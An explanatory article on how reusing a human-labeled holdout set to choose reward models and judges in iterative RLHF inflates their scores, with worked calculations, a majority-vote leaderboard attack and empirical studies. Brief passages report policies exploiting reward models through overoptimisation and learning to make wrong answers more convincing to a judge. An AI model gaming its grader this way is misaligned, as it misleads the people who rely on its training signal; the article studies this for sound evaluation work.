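# Overfitting to reused human-labeled holdout sets in iterative reward training

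## How iterative reward training uses a human-labeled set

Companies train chat assistants partly on human judgments of their answers. Asking a person to judge every answer during training would take far too long, so developers build an automatic grader that imitates those judgments and train the assistant against it. To measure how well the grader imitates people, they compare its verdicts with a human-labeled set, a fixed sample of cases that people have already judged. Labels cost money, so developers tend to reuse one set for many comparisons. If they also use those comparisons to choose which version of the grader to keep, the chosen version's score partly reflects chance features of the sample. Statisticians call this overfitting to the set. The score is then no longer a fair estimate of how often the grader would agree with people on new cases.

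### The training loop

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number as a stand-in for human preference. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the policy, so that the reward model gives its answers higher numbers.

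Preferences are usually collected by having an annotator read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), where r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts r so that the chosen answers score higher than the rejected ones. Developers then test the reward model on other pairs by counting how often the chosen answer scores higher. Guessing gets 50%, and good reward models beat that by less than one might expect. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, reports 63.2% for the helpfulness reward model and 64.5% for the safety one on Meta's own test sets. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, a one-point improvement means ranking ten more pairs correctly.

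A team can prompt an existing language model to grade answers instead of fitting a reward model. A model used this way is called a judge. One well-known prompt, which Lambert reproduces, instructs the model to compare two answers, ignore their length and order, and end with a verdict for A, B or a tie. Developers of leading systems now use judges in training. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 replaced single-number reward models with a judge that follows a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, and Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes its own rubric and ranks answers in a tournament. A prompted judge may need no training, but someone still has to choose its prompt and rubric, and the obvious way to choose them is with a human-labeled set.

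One pass through the steps is seldom enough, because as the policy changes, its answers look less and less like those the reward model learned from. Teams therefore repeat the steps. The latest policy writes new answers, people label them, and the team refits the reward model and trains the policy on the new scores. Meta collected preferences from annotators in weekly batches, trained five successive versions of its policy, and held out 1,000 examples from each batch as a test set.

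The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and ask people whether they like the result. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested only nine reward models this way because the process is "exceedingly expensive". Scoring a candidate reward model on existing labels costs almost nothing by comparison, which largely explains why teams do it so often.

### One thousand pairs through three rounds

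Suppose a team keeps 1,000 labeled pairs out of training. The history below is invented, though its steps are ordinary ones.

In round one, the team trains reward models with three learning rates on two data mixtures, for six runs. It scores each run on the 1,000 pairs during training and stops when accuracy levels off, which happens after ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model). It keeps the best of the sixty checkpoints. In round two, it switches to a judge, tries eight prompts and keeps the best one. Someone then reads the pairs on which the judge and the labelers disagree and rewrites the rubric five times to fix the disagreements. In round three, the team refits the reward model to new preferences, in two runs of ten checkpoints each, and tries three ways of weighting its score against the judge's. The best blend beats the round-two judge by 0.6 points, so the team decides to run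 a fourth round.

| Round | What the 1,000 pairs decide | Scores taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | When to stop each run, which checkpoint to keep, the learning rate, the data mixture | 60 |
| 2 | The judge prompt | 8 |
| 2 | The wording of the rubric | 5, plus a reading of individual errors |
| 3 | When to stop the refitted reward model, and which checkpoint to keep | 20 |
| 3 | The weight of reward model against judge | 3 |
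| 3 | Whether to run a fourth round | None new; the team compares old scores |

That makes 96 scores from a set never used for training. A candidate is any checkpoint, prompt or setting under consideration, and a query is any use of the set that returns information to the people or programs developing candidates. The count of 96 understates what the team learned, since reading the judge's errors one by one reveals far more than a percentage does.

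Most of these steps appear in published work. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how RLHF favors long answers, trained its reward models until accuracy on the evaluation sets stopped rising, then reported results on the same sets. The largest set had 10,000 examples and training rarely ran past two epochs (passes through the data), so the harm was probably slight. Lambert suggests that students build a "held-out" evaluation of 50 to 200 examples, small enough to use while tuning hyperparameters (settings, such as learning rate, fixed before training). That is sensible for an exercise, but chance strongly affects scores on a set that small. *Llama 2* counts an answer as unsafe if it scores below 0.15, and justifies that threshold by its precision and recall on Meta's safety test set. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* fits two parameters on a small labeled set to turn a judge's raw confidence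 into a usable probability.

Rubric wording is the one item on the list that a team can try to settle without human labels. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model rewrote the rubric clauses on which a panel of five judges disagreed most, and human labels were used only to evaluate the result. On SummEval, a collection of graded summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Their agreement with people did not improve. On all three datasets, it was slightly lower than after the same kind of edits to randomly chosen clauses, though the differences were within the noise.

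The standard remedy is to add a third set. *It Takes Two* (2024) splits its preference data into training, development and test sets, stops training when accuracy peaks on the development set, and only then scores the reward model on the test set. The test score stays reliable as long as nobody changes the model after seeing it, but in a project with several rounds, somebody nearly always has a reason to do so.

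### What "held out" means

A test score is trustworthy because the model is independent of the sample used to score it, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Independent here means that knowing the model would give no information about which cases and labels are in the sample. This is a stricter requirement than keeping the labels out of training, which is often all people mean when they call a set held out.

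A(f) is the probability that candidate f agrees with a labeler on a new case, and S(f) is the share of the sample on which it agrees. If the team chose f without using anything it learned from the sample, the sample cases are equivalent to new ones, so S(f) equals A(f) on average over the samples the team might have drawn. This reasoning does not hold if the team chose f because S(f) was high. The same 1,000 pairs can therefore be held out for the first checkpoint the team scores but not for the judge prompt it picks in round two.

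Hiding the labels does not prevent overfitting, because scores carry information about the labels. A program that never sees a label can still recover all of them from a set of 1,000 pairs. It starts with arbitrary verdicts and requests a score, then flips one verdict at a time and requests a new score after each flip. Each flip moves the score up or down by 0.1 percentage points, which shows whether the new verdict is correct. After 1,001 queries the program can score 100% on the set, but it is still guessing on new pairs. A team that keeps a checkpoint because it gained six pairs is doing a small, noisy version of the same thing, even if unintentionally. Some of the six may reflect a better reward model, but others are luck, and the team is selecting for both.

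Dwork and colleagues describe the general pattern as a chain of analyses on one dataset, in which each step takes as input the dataset and the outputs of all earlier steps. Each step may be sound for any earlier outputs fixed in advance. In practice the earlier outputs came from the dataset, so the dataset no longer behaves like an independent sample in later steps, and the guarantees for the individual steps no longer hold. The paper's examples include hyperparameter tuning, stopping rules and decisions by an analyst who has seen earlier results, all of which appear in the table above.

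Repeated scoring on the same set is a milder problem than adaptive reuse, which means scoring candidates that earlier results from the set helped to shape. If the team had written down sixty finished candidates before looking at any score, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would cover the choice among them, because the list would not depend on the sample. But the five rubrics of round two were written in response to earlier results from the same 1,000 pairs, and different pairs would have led to different rubrics.

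The optimism gap, S(f) − A(f), measures this overfitting as a candidate's score on the reused set minus its expected score on new cases from the same distribution. For example, if the round-three blend scores 68.4% on the 1,000 pairs and would average 66.9% on new pairs with the same kinds of prompts, answers and labelers, its gap is 1.5 points. The gap averages zero for a candidate chosen without using the set, though any single gap may be positive or negative by chance. Choosing a candidate by its score on the set normally makes the average gap positive, and its size depends on the size of the set, the number of candidates and how much they differ.

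If the gap is positive, the 68.4% figure is wrong, and the 0.6-point gain that justified a fourth round may not exist. The blend may still be the best candidate the team had.

Repeated scoring on the same test set does not always produce a gap large enough to matter. *RLTHF* (2025), which sends only selected cases to human annotators, reports its reward models' accuracy on a separate test set after every iteration. On a public set of dialogue preferences, accuracy rises from 74.7%, the level of GPT-4o's own labels, to 89.6%. Overfitting from a handful of evaluations on a reasonably large test set does not produce a gain of fifteen points. Reuse matters when someone makes decisions based on differences of a point or two.

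### Other reasons a good score can mislead

A grader can score well and still serve badly for reasons that have nothing to do with repeated choice.

Holdout labels may have leaked into the training data. If a vendor sells the team a large batch of preferences that includes fifty of the 1,000 holdout pairs, and the reward model memorizes them, its score is too high at the first query, before the team has used the score to choose a model. The difference between that score and the model's true accuracy looks just like an optimism gap, but the fix is to find the overlap and delete it. Lambert recounts that the developers of Tülu 3, an open language model, found this kind of overlap when they searched for shared word sequences. Questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark appeared in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset.

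The labeled pairs may also no longer resemble the policy's current answers. If the 1,000 pairs hold short answers from round one and the policy now writes long ones with headings, a reward model can score 66% on the old pairs without overfitting to them and still do much worse on the answers it now has to grade. *Llama 2* warns that accuracy can degrade quickly in this way, which is why Meta gathered new preferences before each new version. Training also shifts the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. This is called reward overoptimisation, and it differs from adaptive reuse, in which developers fit their choice of reward model to the flaws of a sample.

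Repeating the loop with new preferences reduces overoptimisation but does not remove it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds using a large reward model in place of human labelers. The gap between the trained reward models and this substitute narrowed each round, but the gains flattened after about three rounds and a little overoptimisation remained after four. The policies had only 410 million parameters and no person labeled anything, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size. Distinguishing a drifted policy from an overfitted set requires human labels on new cases that have not influenced any earlier decision.

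Fresh labels do not help when the labelers share a bias. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of annotators who mark down a correct answer because it is too advanced for them to follow. A reward model that learns this bias will match their labels equally well on the original 1,000 pairs and on 1,000 new ones, so the optimism gap will be zero. Training can make this worse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that a policy trained against a judge with no reference answer may learn to make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate. If these answers also convince the labelers, their agreement with the judge stays high.

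Finally, the metric may not reflect how the judge will be used. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 as a judge to grade answers from 0 to 100 on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, each with a reference quality score. Across all the answers, the judge's grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many teams would accept. But the judge picked the best of the four answers to a prompt only 31.6% of the time, against roughly 25% for random picking. Its recovery, meaning its improvement over random picking divided by the improvement from perfect picking, was 21.0%.

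The overall correlation was respectable because some prompts draw poor answers from every model, and the judge's grades, like the reference, are low on those prompts and high on easy ones. Differences between prompts accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the judge's grades, but tracking those differences doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. The judge also used only about twenty distinct grades, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. If the judge gives the same grade to four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, the pick is random and its expected quality is about 0.74, yet the correlation over thousands of prompts can still look fine. Comparing two answers directly reduced ties and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on matched pairs,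 but it did worse than separate grades in a stricter best-of-four test that counted the cost.

No reuse is involved here, so another 5,000 prompts of the same kind should give about the same 0.47. The reference scores are proxies for quality, and Landesberg selected among finished answers rather than training a policy. Applying the result to reward training is therefore an inference, though a fairly modest one, because a policy learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

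A set of preference pairs avoids part of the problem because both answers in a pair share a prompt, but it still mixes easy pairs with hard ones. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the test, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 with no change in the judge. In *Llama 2*, Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs where they found one answer significantly better, and on 54.7% where they found the difference negligible or were unsure. A set made up mostly of easy pairs will therefore give a high score to a grader that is close to guessing on hard ones. Late in training, a policy probably produces many hard pairs, because its answers to a prompt have grown alike.

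## Calculating how much reuse can inflate a score

How large the optimism gap can get depends mostly on how a team uses the scores it sees. If it picks the highest score from a list of candidates fixed in advance, the winner's score on 1,000 pairs is typically one to four points too high. If it uses the scores to build a new candidate, the inflation can be much larger. With 250 queries, a grader that guesses at random can appear to agree with people about 65% of the time. Both calculations are short, and a team can redo them with its own numbers.

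### Three sources of error

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that modify themselves over many rounds and keep the changes that score better on a fixed benchmark. Sometimes such a system makes a false promotion, replacing the incumbent (the version in use) with a candidate that is no better. The paper traces these errors to three sources, and all three exist in reward training.

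Three sources of error can make a candidate look better than it is. The first is selection within a round. A team that scores eight judge prompts and keeps the best will tend to keep one that scored well partly by chance on this sample. The second is repeated testing. If a team tests one candidate per round, with a 5% risk of promoting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, the chance of at least one false promotion after twenty rounds of useless candidates is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if the team buys new labels for every round. The third is adaptive dependence, which results from the adaptive reuse described in the previous section and cannot arise if every round gets new labels.

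Standard corrections for multiple testing account for selection and repeated testing. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated error rate by the number of tests, so a team that plans k tests and tolerates a 5% error rate runs each test at 5%/k. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most the sum of the k separate chances, which is 5%, however the tests are related. This also covers selection, because the best of k useless candidates can pass only if at least one of the k passes.

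The argument depends on each test having an error rate of 5%/k, which is true only if the team chose the candidate without using the sample. A useless candidate built from earlier scores on the same sample may be almost certain to pass. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also distinguishes testing many classifiers from designing each new one after seeing the previous one's score.

A correction based on the number of tests would have to count every analysis the team would have run if the sample had come out differently, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. Statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. Suppose the team learns only whether each candidate beat the last one, and designs the next candidate accordingly. Over ten rounds it tests ten candidates, but depending on the results, it could have tested any of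 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. A correction for 1,023 tests is still workable. But if the team sees exact scores on 1,000 pairs, each score can take 1,001 values, so two rounds already allow about a million sequences of scores.

### Picking the best from a fixed list

The selection effect is the easiest of the three to calculate. Suppose a team finishes k candidates before scoring any of them, and each agrees with people on 70% of new pairs. A candidate's score on 1,000 pairs then has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. With this many pairs, the scores closely follow a normal distribution.

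The team keeps the highest score. The candidates in this example are equally good, so the winner's lead is entirely due to chance. If the scores are independent, the highest is expected to exceed 70% by 1.45 points times m_k, the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 candidates, m_k is 1.87, so the winner looks about 2.7 points better than it is. For 100 candidates, m_k is 2.51 and the gap is 3.6 points.

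Real candidates rarely have independent scores. Two checkpoints from one training run get mostly the same pairs right, and an easy sample raises both scores. Luck shared by all the candidates averages zero and does not affect which one wins, so only the remaining variation inflates the winner's expected score. If any two scores have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of this remaining variation is √(1 − ρ) times the full standard error. At a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is √0.2, or about 0.447.

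| Candidates | Winner's average gap, independent scores | Winner's average gap, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.1 |

Teams seldom know the correlation between scores, but they can count how often two candidates give different verdicts. If both have the same accuracy p and differ on a share d of the pairs, then d = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). At 70% accuracy a correlation of 0.8 means that they differ on 84 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent candidates would differ on 420, which is hard to imagine for two checkpoints from the same run. Substituting d into the calculation removes p altogether and gives

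average gap ≈ m_k × √(d / 2n),

where n is the number of labeled pairs. A team that has saved its candidates' verdicts can work this out in a few minutes.

The invented team from the previous section chose the best of sixty checkpoints in round one. At a correlation of 0.8, the table gives an inflation of about 1.5 points for that choice. In round three, the team chose among three ways of weighting the reward model against the judge. If the three were equally good, that choice alone would inflate the score by about half a point, and the gain that led to a fourth round was only 0.6 points. Blends of the same two graders probably correlate at more than 0.8, which would make the round-three inflation smaller.

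These figures assume that the labeled pairs are independent draws. Five pairs from each of 200 prompts hold less information than one pair from each of 1,000 prompts, so the true gap for such a set is probably larger than calculated. Using a single multiplier also assumes the same correlation between any two candidates. Neighboring checkpoints are more similar to each other than to checkpoints from another run, so the answer is approximate.

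The assumption of equal quality makes the estimate pessimistic. When all candidates are equally good, the luckiest one wins, so the winner's luck is as large as it can be. If some are truly better, the winner is selected partly for quality. With two independent candidates, the winner's average gap is 0.8 points if they are equally good and about 0.3 if one is truly three points better. Many of the sixty checkpoints would come from early in training and have no real chance of winning, so sixty overstates the effective number of candidates. A team that wants to publish the winner's score needs either a correction that accounts for these differences in quality or fresh labels.

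For long lists, m_k is roughly √(2 ln k), so the gap grows only with the square root of the logarithm of k. The worst error on the list grows just as slowly. For k candidates fixed in advance, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k exp(−2ε²n), a standard bound that Blum and Hardt (2015) use as their starting point in *The Ladder*. With 1,000 pairs, there is at least a 95% chance that all scores for 100 candidates are within 6.4 points of the truth. For 10,000 candidates, the margin is 8.0 points. Blum and Hardt also prove that, even for candidates fixed in advance, no method of estimating the best one's quality can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(log k / n).

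### Building a candidate from the scores

Blum and Hardt studied machine learning competitions, in which contestants submit predictions for hidden labels and see a score for each submission. They describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the problem. A version of it for 1,000 preference pairs, each labeled A or B, works as follows.

1. Write down k random labelings of the pairs by flipping a coin for every verdict.
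2. Request the score of each labeling.
3. Keep a labeling if it scored above 50%. If it scored below 50%, reverse all its verdicts.
4. For each pair, take the majority vote of the k labelings, and submit the result.

The number of pairs a random labeling gets right varies around n/2 with a standard deviation of √n/2. Step three makes every deviation positive, and the average size of a normal deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. Each labeling therefore has, on average, about 0.4√n more correct verdicts than chance. For 1,000 pairs that is 12.6 extra verdicts, so the labeling is correct on any one pair with probability 51.26%.

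That is a tiny advantage, but voting adds it up. On a given pair the k votes are independent, since each labeling had its own coin flips and the attacker kept or reversed it by its own score. The expected number of correct votes exceeds half by k × 0.4/√n, while the random variation in the count is only √k/2. Dividing one by the other gives 0.8√(k/n), so the majority is right on about

Φ(0.8√(k/n))

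of the labeled pairs, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With 250 queries on 1,000 pairs this is Φ(0.40), or about 65%. On new pairs the labelings are still coin flips and their majority is right half the time.

| Scores requested | Best single random labeling | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 50 | 53.6% | 57.1% | 50% |
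| 100 | 54.0% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 250 | 54.5% | 65.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 78.8% | 50% |

The second column shows the selection effect again, now with labelings that are right half the time. Requesting 250 scores and keeping the best labeling gains 4.5 points, while combining the same 250 labelings by vote gains over 15. The final vote is the only adaptive step, because the attacker can write down all 250 labelings before seeing any scores. A Bonferroni correction for all 251 submissions would not stop the attack, because a score of 65% is more than nine standard errors above chance and would pass at any threshold a team might set.

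The attack in Blum and Hardt's paper is a little weaker because it discards low-scoring labelings, while the version above reverses them. This halves the number of votes, so the score after 250 queries is about 61%. Weighting each vote by how far the labeling's score was from 50% gives about 69% after the same number of queries. When queries are scarce, voting is also more efficient than the previous section's attack, which flips one verdict at a time. After 250 queries, that attack has 250 verdicts right and the rest at chance, for a score of 62.5%.

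Rounding the scores to whole percentages gives little protection. Blum and Hardt's proof holds even if every reported score is off by up to 1/√n, which is 3.2 points for 1,000 pairs, because the attacker only needs to know roughly whether a labeling scores above or below 50%. They also ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them to compute the visible score. The final submission did far better than chance on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000. Adding noise to the scores, or withholding them unless a submission is a clear improvement, limits the attack, as later sections explain.

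The error bound grows as √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n) when a team reacts to each score, because many more candidates are possible. For a fixed list of k candidates, the bound contains the logarithm of k. If every answer is a single yes or no and the team reacts to each one, about 2ᵏ candidates are possible, and the logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k. To go from 100 queries to 10,000 with the same possible error, a team with a fixed list needs about twice as many labels, while a team that reacts to each score needs a hundred times as many if it wants a guarantee.

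### Limits on any method of answering

A better way of reporting scores can improve on these figures, but only up to a point. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman (2014) studied programs that hold n sampled cases and answer questions about the population behind them, such as how often a candidate would agree with people. They proved that no program that runs in a reasonable amount of time, even one that rounds its answers or adds noise to them, can be relied on to stay accurate for more than about n³ questions if each question may depend on earlier answers. When the questions are fixed in advance, simple averages over the sample stay accurate for a number of questions that grows almost exponentially with n.

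*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) reduced the limit from n³ to order n². It can't be lowered much further, because Dwork and colleagues have a practical method that adds noise and can answer roughly n² adaptive questions.

The proofs construct an opponent who knows the population but not which cases are in the sample. The opponent designs a batch of questions using a fingerprinting code, a technique invented to trace pirated films and software through hidden marks. If the program answers accurately, its answers reveal one of the cases it holds. The opponent excludes that case from later questions and starts again. In Hardt and Ullman's version, each of the n cases takes about n² questions, which gives n³. Steinke and Ullman use a code that identifies nearly the whole sample in about n² questions in total. Once nearly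 all the cases have been identified, the program has only a handful left to base its answers on, and the opponent can easily find a question that it gets badly wrong.

Both results rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also require that cases can differ in many ways relative to the size of the sample, which is surely true of pairs of written answers. If each case has on the order of n² attributes, Steinke and Ullman's result needs no cryptographic assumption and holds even if the program has unlimited computing power.

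*The Generic Holdout*, by Nakkiran and Błasiok, compares how many questions a sample of n cases can support in three settings. If the questions are fixed in advance, the number is exponential in n. If later questions depend on earlier answers and the sample is reused naively, the number is only proportional to n. Even sophisticated general remedies raise it only to about n². For 1,000 pairs, n² is a million, but that is a growth rate with an unknown constant in front, so a team shouldn't assume that a million questions are safe. Plain scores, reported without these remedies, become unreliable much sooner.

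### The number of possible labels

The majority vote works unusually well on preference pairs because each pair has only two possible verdicts. A labeling that scores below 50% is as useful to the attacker as one that scores above it, since reversing its verdicts gives a score above 50%. With 1,000 possible labels, learning that one was probably wrong would still leave 999 others.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved this in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. Suppose a test set has n examples and m equally likely labels, and the attacker knows nothing about which labels are correct. If the number of queries, k, is below about n/m, no attack can gain more than roughly √(k/(mn)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of queries an attacker needs for the same inflation therefore grows in proportion to m. Their practical attack gained less,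 about √(k/(m²n)).

Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, found an efficient attack that reaches the limit. In the single-query version, the attacker first predicts label 1 for every case. If at least 1/m of the predictions are correct, the attacker submits them again, and otherwise submits label 2 for every case. The general version divides the cases into groups and does something similar in each. As in the majority vote, only the final submission has to depend on the scores.

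Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, an image benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes. Their best attack started from a model that was right about 75% of the time and gained about three points with 5,000 queries. The formula for guessing on 50,000 binary labels gives a gain of ten points for the same number of queries. Their most effective strategy considered only the two labels that the model ranked most likely for each image, which made most of the problem binary. The same could happen with a judge that grades answers from 1 to 10. If nearly every answer is plausibly a 7 or an 8, the other eight grades offer little protection.

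They advise applying the theory with n as the number of hard cases and m as the number of plausible labels for them. Consider a judge with 70% accuracy on 1,000 pairs that is effectively guessing on 400 of them and right on 500 of the other 600. An attacker can keep the judge's answers on the 600 fixed and vary only those on the 400. After 250 queries, the majority vote is right on Φ(0.8√(250/400)), or about 74%, of the hard pairs, and the overall score rises from 70% to 79%. Having fewer hard pairs reduces the total gain, which was over 15 points when all 1,000 were coin flips, but makes the score on the hard pairs even less reliable. The Llama 2 results in the previous section showed that real preference sets contain such pairs.

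### What the worst case predicts for a well-meaning team

A worst-case bound covers every possible way of using k scores, including ways nobody would choose, so it is mainly useful for ruling out guarantees. Because a team could use the majority vote, nobody can guarantee that after 250 exact scores on 1,000 pairs, the next candidate's score will be within five points of its true value. To get such a guarantee, a team has to limit what it does with the scores or how much they reveal.

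The bound probably far overestimates the inflation most teams will see. The majority vote assigns each pair a verdict unrelated to its text. A judge has to base its verdicts on what the answers say, and a new sentence in its rubric changes many verdicts at once, so it is difficult to fit the quirks of individual pairs. Most candidates also resemble earlier ones, and a team that discards losing candidates never combines the small amounts of information in their scores.

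In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, reuse inflated the score far less than the majority vote would. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and the simplest selection rule promoted whichever scored best on the same 2,000 cases. At the end, those cases overstated the system's improvement by 0.43 points on average. With 1,600 queries on 2,000 coin-flip labels, the majority vote would gain about 26 points. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the classifier predicted forest cover from tabular data and was much better than chance to begin with. But that alone is unlikely to explain a factor of sixty.

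However, even well-intentioned analysts can get false results by reusing data. Dwork and colleagues point to Freedman's paradox, a simulation of a procedure many analysts have used. The analyst fits a regression to pure noise, drops the variables that look insignificant, and fits it again to the same data. After this single adaptive step, the second regression shows significant relationships, though none exist.

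Reward training has similar steps. Feldman and colleagues note that their weighted vote produces results close to those of common methods for combining models. A team carries out the final step of the attack when it weights ten judges based on their scores on the human-labeled set and then scores the combination on that same set. With ten random labelings, this would add about three points. Ten competent judges disagree on fewer pairs, so I expect a smaller gain.

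Automated search resembles the attack more closely than a person's work does. A program that rewrites judge prompts to raise a score can make thousands of queries and keep changes that a person would reject as senseless. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tested how vulnerable current language-model benchmarks are to a deliberate version of the attack. They took two models with different weaknesses, generated thousands of random rules for choosing which model answers each question, and combined the successful rules by majority vote. Even when the evaluator disclosed only new record scores, the combined system ranked first on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials, averaged over four benchmarks, but never on held-out questions.

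When the evaluator instead disclosed a system's separate task scores whenever no earlier system had matched or beaten it on every task, the figure rose to 95.2%. More criteria give a candidate more ways to be the best at something, and each disclosure reveals a little more about the sample. A team that scores its reward models separately for helpfulness, safety and several kinds of prompt is in a similar position. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions per benchmark. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same weakness. They suggest that the similarity of real models and the structured way developers use feedback may explain why reuse has often done little harm.

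## How much overfitting reuse has caused in practice

Years of reuse have done little measurable harm on the best-known public benchmarks. But those benchmarks have large test sets, and the models tested on them improved by many points. By contrast, a team training a reward model often has to choose between close candidates using a small set of noisy labels. In controlled experiments on small text datasets with two possible labels, keeping the best of thirty settings inflated the winner's score by about half a point to two points on average. Direct evidence from reward training is limited. One experiment with a reward model found little overfitting, and one tuned judge prompt may have overfitted badly.

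### New test sets for old benchmarks

For years, researchers compared models on the same test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set as close to the original as they could and scored existing models on it. If developers had been fitting their models to the old images, accuracy should fall on the new ones, and it should fall most for the newest models, which developers chose after the most reuse.

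Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points, but the newer and better models lost less. The same researchers then repeated the exercise with ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, with the models in almost the same order as before. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Gains that came from luck would have shrunk on the new images instead. The researchers conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse did not cause the drops.

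This is good evidence against overfitting that grows as scores rise. It is weaker evidence against a small inflation shared by all the models, because that would lower every score by the same amount and leave the order unchanged. One point of shared inflation would be hard to detect in an eleven-point drop.

Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, offers a cleaner comparison. Throughout a competition, contestants see their scores on a public test set, but a separate private set, used only once, decides the final ranking. If both sets come from the same source, a gap between the scores cannot be due to harder cases in one set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the public and final rankings in more than one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first fifteen years,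 also finds that public and private scores usually move together, although the gap is large in some competitions.

One exception is the Higgs boson challenge, a physics competition with close to 2,000 participants. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its results show a sharp peak on the public data that is missing from the private data. Eighth place is still an excellent result in a field that large, so the team had a good model, but it had chosen its final settings partly by luck.

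### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, directly measured the effect of choosing hyperparameters on the test set. In each run, they split the data at random, trained thirty models with randomly drawn hyperparameters, and selected the model with the highest validation accuracy and the model with the highest test accuracy. They then compared the test accuracy of these two models. They trained 36,000 models in total, with thirty runs for each of eight model designs on each of five benchmarks.

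In the main experiments, the validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same pool, so the two winners are equally good on average. Selection inflates only the test winner's test score, so the average difference between the two winners' test scores is the test winner's average optimism gap.

Two of the benchmarks are CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, which is a simplified version of a handwritten digit dataset. The other three are text tasks with two possible labels. In RTE, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, in MRPC whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical.

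| Benchmark | Test cases | Runs with no gap | Average gap | Gap from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 48.3% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 41.2% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 20.0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 12.9% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| RTE | 509 | 25.8% | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The average gaps are means over the eight model designs. The last column applies the previous section's calculation to thirty equally good candidates whose scores have a correlation of 0.8, which gives 2.04 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √0.2 for average accuracy p and n test cases. Although the correlation of 0.8 was only an illustration, the results are within a factor of two of the measured gaps on all five benchmarks. This suggests that the formula gives a reasonable estimate of the gap a search like this will produce. It does not show that the true correlation is 0.8, because the thirty models were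 not equally good.

When a run had no gap, it was nearly always because the same configuration scored best on both sets. That happened in almost half the CIFAR-10 runs but only about an eighth of the MRPC runs. Fregonara and colleagues attribute the difference to the small, noisy test sets of the text tasks, which make the same configuration less likely to score best on both. When they raised the number of configurations to 100 and enlarged the sets to 10,000 cases each for one MNIST-1D network, the share of runs with no gap stayed at about half.

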